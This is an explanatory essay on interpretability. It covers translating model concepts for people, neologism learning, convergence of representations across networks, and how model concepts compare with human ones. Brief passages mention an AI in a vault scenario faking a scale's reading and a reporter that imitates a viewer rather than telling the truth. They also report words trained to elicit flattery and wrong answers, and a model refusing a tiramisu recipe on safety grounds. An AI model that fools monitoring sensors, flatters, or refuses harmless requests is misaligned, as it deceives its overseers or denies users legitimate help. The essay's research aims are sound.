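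Testing a map on new cases can also reveal that it has memorised its examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, the maps had low accuracy. Developers of a reporter for the vault could stage thefts that fool ordinary viewers and check the reporter's answers against what they know happened. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but the test couldn't cover attacks that the developers don't understand either.

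Training history could supply evidence that is missing from the finished network, much as a name's history helps determine what it refers to on Kripke's account. Researchers could record when a feature first appears, what the network was learning at the time, and how the feature later changes. This would help rule out the coffee cup, but it wouldn't separate diamonds from pictures of diamonds if the network had always encountered the two together. A scale under the pedestal would help until the AI found a way to fake the scale's reading as well.

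Two translations that agree on every case anyone cares about are equally good, so people don't need a unique one. The tests above can eliminate many bad translations, but they are weakest where a person can't tell what happened, which is also where a translator would be most useful. If "diamond" is a natural latent, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that a correct translation exists, but training may not find it.

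### What a correct translation leaves out

Even a perfect translator can express only what the person has concepts for. Christiano gives the example of an AI that models bacteria and a person who has never heard of them. The AI's model may contain several infections that behave differently, but the map c translates them all as "the patient is ill", so the differences in what happens next look like chance to the person.

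Christiano suspects this is usually manageable, because things people can't describe matter to them only through consequences they can describe. The person can still ask whether the patient will recover, and the AI can use everything it represents about bacteria to work out the answer.

But the person has to know which question to ask. Suppose a surgical robot turns every molecule in a pet dog into its mirror image. The dog's organs all work, and a vet would find nothing wrong. If the owner asks whether the dog is healthy, a translator might reasonably output "yes", but the dog will starve because its mirrored body can't live on its usual food. Mirroring a diamond, by contrast, would make no difference to anyone. Matching the AI's variables to the word "healthy" doesn't settle whether the word covers the mirrored dog, since that depends on what the owner wants to know. An owner who understood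 that molecules can be left- or right-handed would know to ask whether the dog could still use ordinary food.

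## The case for teaching people the model's concepts

The dog's owner had to learn a new concept before they could ask the useful question. Some researchers want people to do this deliberately, by studying how models group things and coining words for the groups that English doesn't name. For example, a model that predicts how patients react to drug summaries might group summaries that are accurate but give readers no reason to ask about side effects. If people called such summaries "plim", a patient could ask for one that isn't plim.

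### Why existing words can mislead

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They expect even concepts that look shared to differ on close inspection. In 2017, for instance, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume the neuron responds to whatever they would call sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentimentₘ, with an m for "machine", as a reminder that nobody has yet worked out where it differs from the human concept. Similar labelling might have helped with the probes that seemed to detect correct answers but actually detected likely ones.

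Other machine concepts may have no close human equivalent. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in their second game surprised expert players. The move may have relied on a pattern that no person had noticed.

Hewitt and colleagues favor new words over long descriptions in ordinary English, though they accept that such a description may exist for any concept. They ask us to imagine having no word for "house". We would have to explain what we mean every time, and we couldn't form words like "courthouse" and "houseboat". People can negate a new word or combine it with other words. To last, it has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. The researchers doubt that a complete map of a network's workings could replace new words, since biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't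 understand it.

Work on natural language autoencoders gives some evidence for the objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to describe a model's activations in English, then recovered most of the variation in the activations from those descriptions. English may be unable to express the rest, or the method may be imperfect.

### Adding one word to a model

Hewitt and colleagues' method, *neologism learning*, teaches a model a new word without changing anything else about it. Researchers freeze all the model's weights and add one token to its vocabulary. The token's vector, e, starts as a copy of the vector for some unrelated word. They then collect prompts x that end with a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new token. Each prompt comes with an answer y⁺ that shows the concept and an ordinary answer y⁻ that doesn't. Training adjusts only e, to find

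min over e of the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where the loss L falls as the model gives y⁺ more probability, both in itself and relative to y⁻. If a prompt doesn't contain the new word, the model behaves exactly as before.

The researchers can then ask the model what the new word means, which they call *self-verbalisation*. They check the answer by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and seeing whether it has the same effect (*plug-in evaluation*).

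Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this with seven concepts on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. Their measure was the share of the gap that a word closed between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers:

(score with the word − usual score) / (training score − usual score).

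For example, Gemma's answers averaged 787 words, and the training answers for "short" averaged 90. The new word closed 105% of that gap, bringing Gemma's average down to about 55 words.

Gemma also gave single-word synonyms and answered twelve questions about each word, such as what kind of responses the word described. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction, which appears in the table as the long description.

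| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

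The long descriptions did well considering that Gemma was trained only on examples of each concept, not descriptions. Their success is partly due to Gemini, however, which wrote the final instructions. The synonyms did much worse, and some of them may reflect the vector that training started from. The words for flattery and wrong answers both started as copies of "single". Gemma's synonyms included "unmatched" and "unique" for the flattery word, and "small" and "tiny" for the wrong-answer word.

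### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early experiment, researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms for the word for single-sentence answers. Gemma described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then gave a list that included "no", "absence" and "lack".

Although this looked like a failure, the researchers tried "lack" in a prompt. When they asked Gemma to "Give me a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they look odd or unrelated to people but have a similar effect on models. The thesaurus error detector looks for comparable surprises among ordinary English words.

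*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a later blog post about the research, argues that "lack" described the new word better than "single-sentence" did. When asked for a single-sentence answer, Gemma gave one sentence, but not in the same clipped style. If the post is right, the training answers had taught Gemma something that the researchers' label for them left out.

By the measure in the table, "lack" closed about 65% of the gap, while "statement", a much less surprising synonym, closed 86%. "Record" had no effect, so not every odd word shortens answers. But "lack" may be less alien than it seems, because a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing. According to an online summary of the 2026 conference version of *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, "lack" cut GPT-5's answers from 29 sentences to 5.5, but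 GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic", so it may have misread the word.

Gemma's explanation about Ancient Greek was false even though the synonym worked, so passing the plug-in test doesn't make an explanation true. The description for wrong answers is a clearer case, because the training answers contained factual mistakes but the description was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to be "completely unhelpful and brief". Those replies scored as even more wrong than the training answers, so the description reached 127%. Someone who relied on the description would expect gibberish and might miss a fluent, plausible error.

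Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar objection to descriptions of activations. A text can contain enough information to identify a model's internal state and still be wrong about what that state does. They prefer tests that don't depend on the explanation. In one they discuss, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as it should if the feature represented Texas.

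### Do the new words do more than old ones?

If people could get the same results with ordinary instructions, they would have little reason to learn a new vocabulary. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions on Mistral 7B. For answers under 50 words, a new word closed 95.5% of the gap and a plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the plain instruction did better, closing 85.7% of the gap compared with 69.2% for the new word.

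But English already has words for "short" and "child-friendly", so these concepts are a poor test of the argument. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer, a concept with no English name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. This is better evidence that a new word can convey something hard to convey otherwise, although the people who use it still don't know what those answers have in common.

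New words are also less flexible than the comparison with "houseboat" suggests. Hewitt and colleagues trained each word in one fixed sentence, and five of the words closed 101% of the gap on average in that sentence. They closed 75% when the researchers reworded the request and 52% when a request combined two of the words. Longer training on varied sentences raised these figures to 96% and 76%. Park and colleagues trained their words in a single sentence. When a prompt contained both words, the child-friendly one closed only 23.4% of its gap.

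### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Most of these experiments taught models a concept that people already had, and later work such as *Skill Neologisms* uses new words to teach models skills. The argument for a shared vocabulary also requires teaching people the model's concepts.

In an early attempt, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score its own answers out of five and trained a word, goodₘ, on the answers it scored highest and lowest. Asking for "extremely goodₘ" answers produced an average score of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not goodₘ" ones. When asked for an "extremely not goodₘ" answer, the model refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. This could teach a person that the model tends to rate refusals poorly, but the difference in scores was small.

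*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had shown that researchers could read many familiar concepts from its network, even though it had never seen a human game, and Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ones.

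AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t moves of each, they looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The preferred continuation therefore scores at least as high as the other along v at every step. They reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

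Many of these vectors were useless or stood for something players already knew, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that disagreed with the final version about the best move in more than 80% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and checked whether it improved more than a student trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Next they tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

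Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved about four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and attempted about four new ones. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero moves it two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work.

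All four improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest improvement was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues regard the study as a proof of concept because it involved so few people and puzzles. They point out that the solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped test this.

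The grandmasters also learned the concepts without any new words for them, and even the researchers found it hard to say what some of a concept's puzzles had in common. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts than that they need a new vocabulary to do so. Words for the concepts might still help the grandmasters discuss what they learned.

### Using a word without understanding it

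Someone can use "lack" to get short answers without knowing why it works. Hewitt and colleagues agree that referring to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. Their modest goal is for people to be able to communicate something useful with a new word, such as a request for goodₘ answers that are also short.

That is enough for ordering a recipe, but a developer who wants honest summaries also needs to know what effect a word will have in untested cases. The grandmasters' second set of puzzles was a better test of understanding because the positions were new to them. Developers could similarly show people examples of plim summaries and ask them to predict which new summaries the model would put in the same group.

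Some concepts may be too difficult for anyone to learn. Hewitt and colleagues respond with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can master some things with help that they couldn't master alone. They say new words should name concepts just beyond what people already understand. Schut and colleagues recruited world champions for this reason. But most people who rely on an AI system are not experts in what it does, and they would have to trust the few who had learned its concepts, as they trust tree experts about beeches. Hewitt and colleagues also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, which would give people more reason to learn new concepts but might put more of them out of reach.

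Chess players agree that the aim is to win, but people who learn to recognise plim summaries perfectly may never have considered whether such a summary is dishonest. If so, they have no settled opinion for a specification to record. The model's category can't supply one, because the model formed it to predict how readers respond, not to judge writers.

Sometimes the answer follows from what people already care about. The dog's owner had no views on left- and right-handed molecules, but didn't want the dog to starve. Patients who missed a dangerous side effect because a summary was plim would probably object too. In less obvious cases, people's first opinion of a new category may depend on the examples they learned it from. A drug company that taught patients the word "plim" using only harmless summaries could leave them thinking that plim summaries are fine.

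## Do neural networks converge on the same concepts?

If every new model grouped summaries in its own way, people would have to learn a fresh set of words like "plim" for each one. If separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts instead, one vocabulary or translation could serve many of them, and the natural abstraction hypothesis would look more plausible. Researchers have tried to find out by measuring *representational alignment*, the similarity between two networks' representations of the same items. (Despite the name, it doesn't measure whether a system does what people want.)

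### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, training objectives and data are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a caption describing it are like two shadows of one scene. An image model learns from photographs and a language model from text, but both may do best by representing the scene itself.

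Huh and colleagues expect neural networks to converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best of these representations, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They prove convergence for an idealised world in which every picture, and every sentence, corresponds to exactly one event. Some training methods teach a network to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. With enough data, the dot product of the network's vectors for observations a and b becomes

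f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. The probabilities depend only on the events, so an image model and a language model end up with the same dot products, apart from the constant. Real captions break the assumption because they leave out most of what a picture shows, and nobody can photograph a belief in freedom of speech.

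Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that the ones that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also gave image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations resembled those of the image models. But the highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether that meant strong or weak agreement.

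### Two measures on five pictures

An example with made-up numbers shows what such scores measure. An image model processes five pictures, and two language models process their captions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model represents each item with one number instead of thousands.

| | Image model | Language model A | Language model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Husky | 1 | 2 | 7 |
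| Poodle | 3 | 3 | 26 |
| Car | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Bus | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap with the image model | | 0.8 | 1 |
| CKA with the image model | | 0.99 | 0.24 |

Huh and colleagues used *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each item, we list the k closest items in each model, calculate the share of neighbours the two lists have in common, then average that share over all items. Here k is 1. The husky's nearest neighbour is the wolf in the image model but the poodle in language model A. The other four items have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 4/5.

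*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the whole layout. We subtract each model's average vector from its vectors and then take the dot product of every pair of items. If Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the dot products for items i and j in the two models,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 when the two sets of dot products are proportional. When each item is represented by one number, CKA is the squared correlation between two columns of the table. The husky's change of neighbour in language model A barely affects CKA, because the large gap between animals and vehicles remains. Language model B has all the right nearest neighbours, but its wolf is closer to the car than to the poodle, so its CKA is low.

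Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They preferred comparing nearest neighbours because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They used each item's ten nearest neighbours, so a score of 0.16 means that 1.6 of them matched on average.

### What unrelated networks would score

We can shuffle the captions, so that the wolf's caption might go with the picture of the bus, and recalculate the scores to estimate how high two models would score by chance. In the five-picture example, both measures average 0.25 over all possible shuffles, so language model B's CKA is no better than chance.

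The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n items, whatever the networks. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it is about 0.01, far below 0.16. The chance level of CKA also depends on the networks. If each network's vectors spread evenly over d dimensions, it is d/(n − 1), which for 1,024 items is about 0.10 with 100 dimensions and 0.49 with 500. Larger networks usually have vectors with more dimensions, so their CKA can be higher by chance alone.

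Networks with more layers are more likely to get a high similarity score by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the highest score.

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They shuffled the items many times and repeated the search over layers each time. They then found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded, and rescaled the real score s to

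(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if s was below the threshold. When they tested this *calibration* on random numbers, raw CKA rose with the length of the vectors, but calibrated CKA stayed at zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly place the same items near one another, but found little evidence that the overall layouts converge. They called this the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

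### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a lenient test. In a small collection, both models may treat two cars as neighbours because there are no better matches. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) still compared ten nearest neighbours but enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars to choose from, the image model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a car of the same make.

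Pairs of image models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues raised k in proportion to the number of items, the overlap between image and language models held steady. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the cases within each category differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole difference.

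They also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. That may be partly because the Wikipedia captions are short and often say little about the picture. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and found a correlation of 0.46 between general knowledge and neighbour overlap on the Wikipedia items. On pictures with detailed captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Overlap on the detailed captions exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items at a time, so their results don't contradict the finding about fine distinctions.

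### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap with CKA, but the two measures differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues separated these differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by using a global measure that ignores exact distances.

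They joined all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, called a *minimum spanning tree*, and counted the links that two models shared. In the five-picture example, the image model's tree runs wolf–husky–poodle–car–bus. Language model B's tree runs bus–car–wolf–husky–poodle. The two trees share three of their four links, though the links have very different lengths.

On the same 204 pairs, after calibration, You and colleagues found that tree overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depended on how well its lengths d₁ and d₂ in the two models matched:

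weight = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / t).

A 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 91% when the tolerance t is 1, and to 39% when t is 0.1. At t = 0.1, neighbour overlap fell to an average of 39% of its original value, and tree overlap to 35%. At t = 0.01, both fell to about 6%. A stricter test lowers every score, so some fall was inevitable, but the increase in overlap with model size also weakened. You et al. concluded that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

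The tree result may add less than it seems to, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, as Shi, Han and colleagues point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). All three links that language model B shares with the image model are nearest-neighbour links, as were about 88% of the shared links in the real pairs that Shi and colleagues examined. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but they have not been shown to match more often in larger models. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of nearest neighbours, and is weak evidence that the global layout converges.

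### When calibration removes the trend

Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score over all layers, so their threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, even if the real agreement is in other layers. For example, if a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 and a large one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.30, calibration turns these scores into 0.125 and 0.07, and the large model now looks less similar.

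Something like this happened in three of the four language model families tested. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with image models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose a middle or final layer in advance, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four model families. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results each rest on only three model sizes, too few to establish a trend either way. Calibration still stops unrelated networks from looking similar, as Gröger and colleagues intended. It is less reliable for deciding whether similarity grows with model size, and Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question.

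Neighbour overlap also depends on such choices. Normalising the vectors differently changed its correlation with model size in the BLOOMZ family from 0.84 to −0.92 at the middle layer.

Ranking the tests by strictness resolves much of the dispute. Networks with identical distances must also have the same neighbours and trees, but networks can share neighbours without having the same distances. The neighbour test also becomes stricter when the collection grows while k, the number of neighbours compared, stays at 10. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to this. So image and language models can share many more neighbours than expected by chance in a small collection, share few in a huge one, and differ in their exact distances. The studies still conflict on whether the overall layouts become more alike as models improve.

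The case for global agreement is stronger among language models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares 23 models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction in a model's vectors that most increases its tendency to produce the word. They compared these directions across the models using a version of CKA whose chance level is zero. The average similarity was 0.78 in late layers, and 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

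They also fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's on some of the words and tested it on others. Between language models, the rotated directions recovered 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. In one test, they rotated the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, which learned only from text, into a model that processes images. When they added it to that model's vectors for a photograph of a dog, the model's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". This is encouraging for translation because a rotation is too simple to perform the task itself.

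### Similar representations of what?

Even perfect similarity between representations wouldn't settle what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose an internal state occurs when a dog is present, but also when a horse stands in poor light. As with the output of SmartCredit, the imaginary loan scorer, the causes don't settle whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "a dog or a badly lit horse" and is always right.

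Comparing a network's internal state with a similar one in another network doesn't show which of two interpretations is correct, because both could fit the second network too. For example, two classifiers trained on the same pictures of wolves in snow could have identical representations and both be detecting snow rather than wolves.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie what a state represents to its function in the whole system. Early versions of these theories derived functions from evolution, which would exclude language models. In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, functions can also come from learning and feedback. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what a representation does when a network performs a task. Murphy and Brostow's experiment begins to do this by showing that the rotated vector changed which animal the model named, but it can't show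 whether the vector represents elephants or pictures of elephants.

The objection applies to the claim that networks are recovering the structure of reality, but not to the weaker claim that they develop similar and useful ways of organising their data.

### Natural categories or shared human data?

Whether similar representations support the natural abstraction hypothesis depends as much on why they are similar as on how similar they are. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories. That data reflects people's choices about what to photograph, how to caption it, and which distinctions to name. Murphy and Brostow found that their rotations also worked on image classifiers trained without text, but those classifiers had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 human-defined classes. Huh and colleagues themselves note that developers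 often aim for systems that resemble people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

A better test of convergence would compare capable systems that learned about the same world without human data. AlphaZero comes closer to this, since it developed many familiar chess concepts without training on human games. But chess has a fixed goal and exact rules, so this result is only weak evidence about categories in an open-ended world.

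Low scores are not strong evidence against the hypothesis either. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that someone could calculate one agent's latent variable from another's. Two networks could meet that condition and still differ in which inputs they place close together and how far apart they place them.

The difference between networks' agreement on broad and fine distinctions may be the most useful result for choosing a standard. If networks trained on different kinds of data agree that dogs differ from buses, that distinction is probably easy to find in the world. People seldom argue about distinctions that broad, but they do argue about finer ones, such as whether an accurate summary that omits a side effect is honest. Pictures are also poor evidence about honesty, because a photograph rarely shows what a writer believed.

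Two language models might well agree closely on which summaries are honest, since they learned from much of the same text and often had similar later training. They could then share a mistake, such as treating flattery as harmless, and their agreement would make the mistake harder to notice. To find it, researchers have to compare the models' judgments with people's.

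## How closely do models' concepts match people's?

Psychologists study people's concepts by asking them to compare, sort and describe things, and researchers now give AI models the same tasks. A model's score is hard to interpret by itself because people also disagree with one another, so many of these studies estimate a *human ceiling*, a limit set by how well different people's answers match.

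### Objects

In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The choice is easy for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but harder for a knife, a table and a candelabra. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested image models against 1.46 million such choices covering 1,854 kinds of object. They defined a model's choice as the picture left over after pairing the two whose vectors in that model were most similar.

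If 60% of people pick the knife from a set of three pictures, nobody can predict a random person's answer more than 60% of the time. Averaged over many sets, this limit is about 67%, while random guessing is right 33% of the time. How well a model matched people hardly depended on its size or design, and the correlation with its accuracy at classifying photographs was only 0.10. Its training data and objective mattered more.

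Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, gave 77 open language models a similar task in words. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as whether a banjo or a car is more similar to a lion. The researchers used the answers to place the objects on a map with 30 dimensions, where similar objects are close together. They then rotated, shifted and resized this map to fit one based on 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, and calculated

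R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (total variation in the human map).

A perfect match would score 1, and the best models scored roughly 0.5. *Instruction tuning*, which trains a model that only predicts text to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a high score. Larger models also scored higher, but size made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the models' other features. Some of the mismatch may come from the tasks, since people picked the odd one out from pictures while the models compared words.

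### Retraining models on human judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that they could make image models more human-like by reweighting the information in their vectors. They learned a matrix W, defined the similarity of pictures i and j as Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ)·(Wxⱼ), and adjusted W to make people's choices as probable as possible under

P(i and j belong together) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

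For example, if the similarities are 3 for cat and dog, 1 for cat and candelabra, and 0 for dog and candelabra, the candelabra is the odd one out with probability 0.84. The improvement carried over to new objects and to experiments in which people arranged pictures on a screen. So the models already had much of the information behind people's choices but weighted it differently.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used this reweighting to retrain whole models. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers first adjusted one large model until it predicted people's choices 61.7% of the time, close to the ceiling. They then used this "teacher" to generate judgments for many new sets of photographs, and trained other models to reproduce its probabilities. They tested the retrained models on three kinds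 of new human judgments.

| Pictures in each set | Match before retraining | Match after retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category and one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model can score above the human figure because the researchers compared it with the majority's choice, which individual people don't always share.

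The low scores for broad categories are compatible with the finding that different networks agree on them, because the comparisons between networks mostly tested whether a network puts dogs near other dogs, which image models do well. People also see a dog and a fish as related because both are animals, and the models often did not capture this. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour or texture until retraining moved them closer to other animals.

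Retraining also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's. For the broadest comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The retrained models also did better on other tasks. When they learned new classes from one labelled picture each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. This fits the view that human categories reflect real patterns in the world, but people chose the classes in those tests, such as types of flower, which gave human-like groupings an advantage.

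Something similar may work for language. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) reports that models trained to predict concepts instead of single tokens came closer to people's ratings of sentence similarity. Models trained with random synonyms improved less, so the gain came from the words' meanings, not from added variety.

### Categories and their typical members

Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, though they know both are birds. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the vectors of more than 40 language models reflect both kinds of judgment, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s psychology experiments.

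To test the boundaries between categories, researchers had a standard algorithm sort each model's vectors into as many groups as people use. They then measured how well these groups overlapped with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55, each measured at its best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size.

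Models matched people less well on typicality, which is how good an example of a category something is. If a model's vectors reflect typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the rank correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2, and the best were around 0.4. But a model could store typicality in some other form, as OthelloGPT did with the colours of its stones.

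Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. They score a set of categories by adding its average spread to the number of bits it preserves about which item is which,

log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n,

where N is the number of items and n the size of each category. Eight items in two groups of four, for example, give 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The models' groups had lower, and so better, totals than the human categories. This comparison favours the models, because it measures spread by the distances between their own vectors, and the sorting algorithm chooses groups that keep those distances small. Human categories would probably look inefficient by this measure even if they were ideal for people's purposes.

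Shani and colleagues needed access to models' vectors, so they couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested newer models by asking them which everyday events are typical, and found that they mostly disagreed with people. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with written reasoning scored above 0.4 on both measures of agreement (0.43 and 0.51), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The poor match on typicality therefore doesn't come only from how Shani and colleagues read the vectors.

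### Abstract words

Words like "honest" have no typical example that anyone could photograph. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied such words by repeating two experiments in which people list whatever a word brings to mind. For "art", someone might list a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity.

One experiment sorted answers about 293 abstract nouns into four kinds: things people sense or do, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. For each kind, the researchers calculated how often it came up for each word and correlated the models' frequencies with people's. To score well, a model has to mention feelings for the same words that people do, not just equally often overall.

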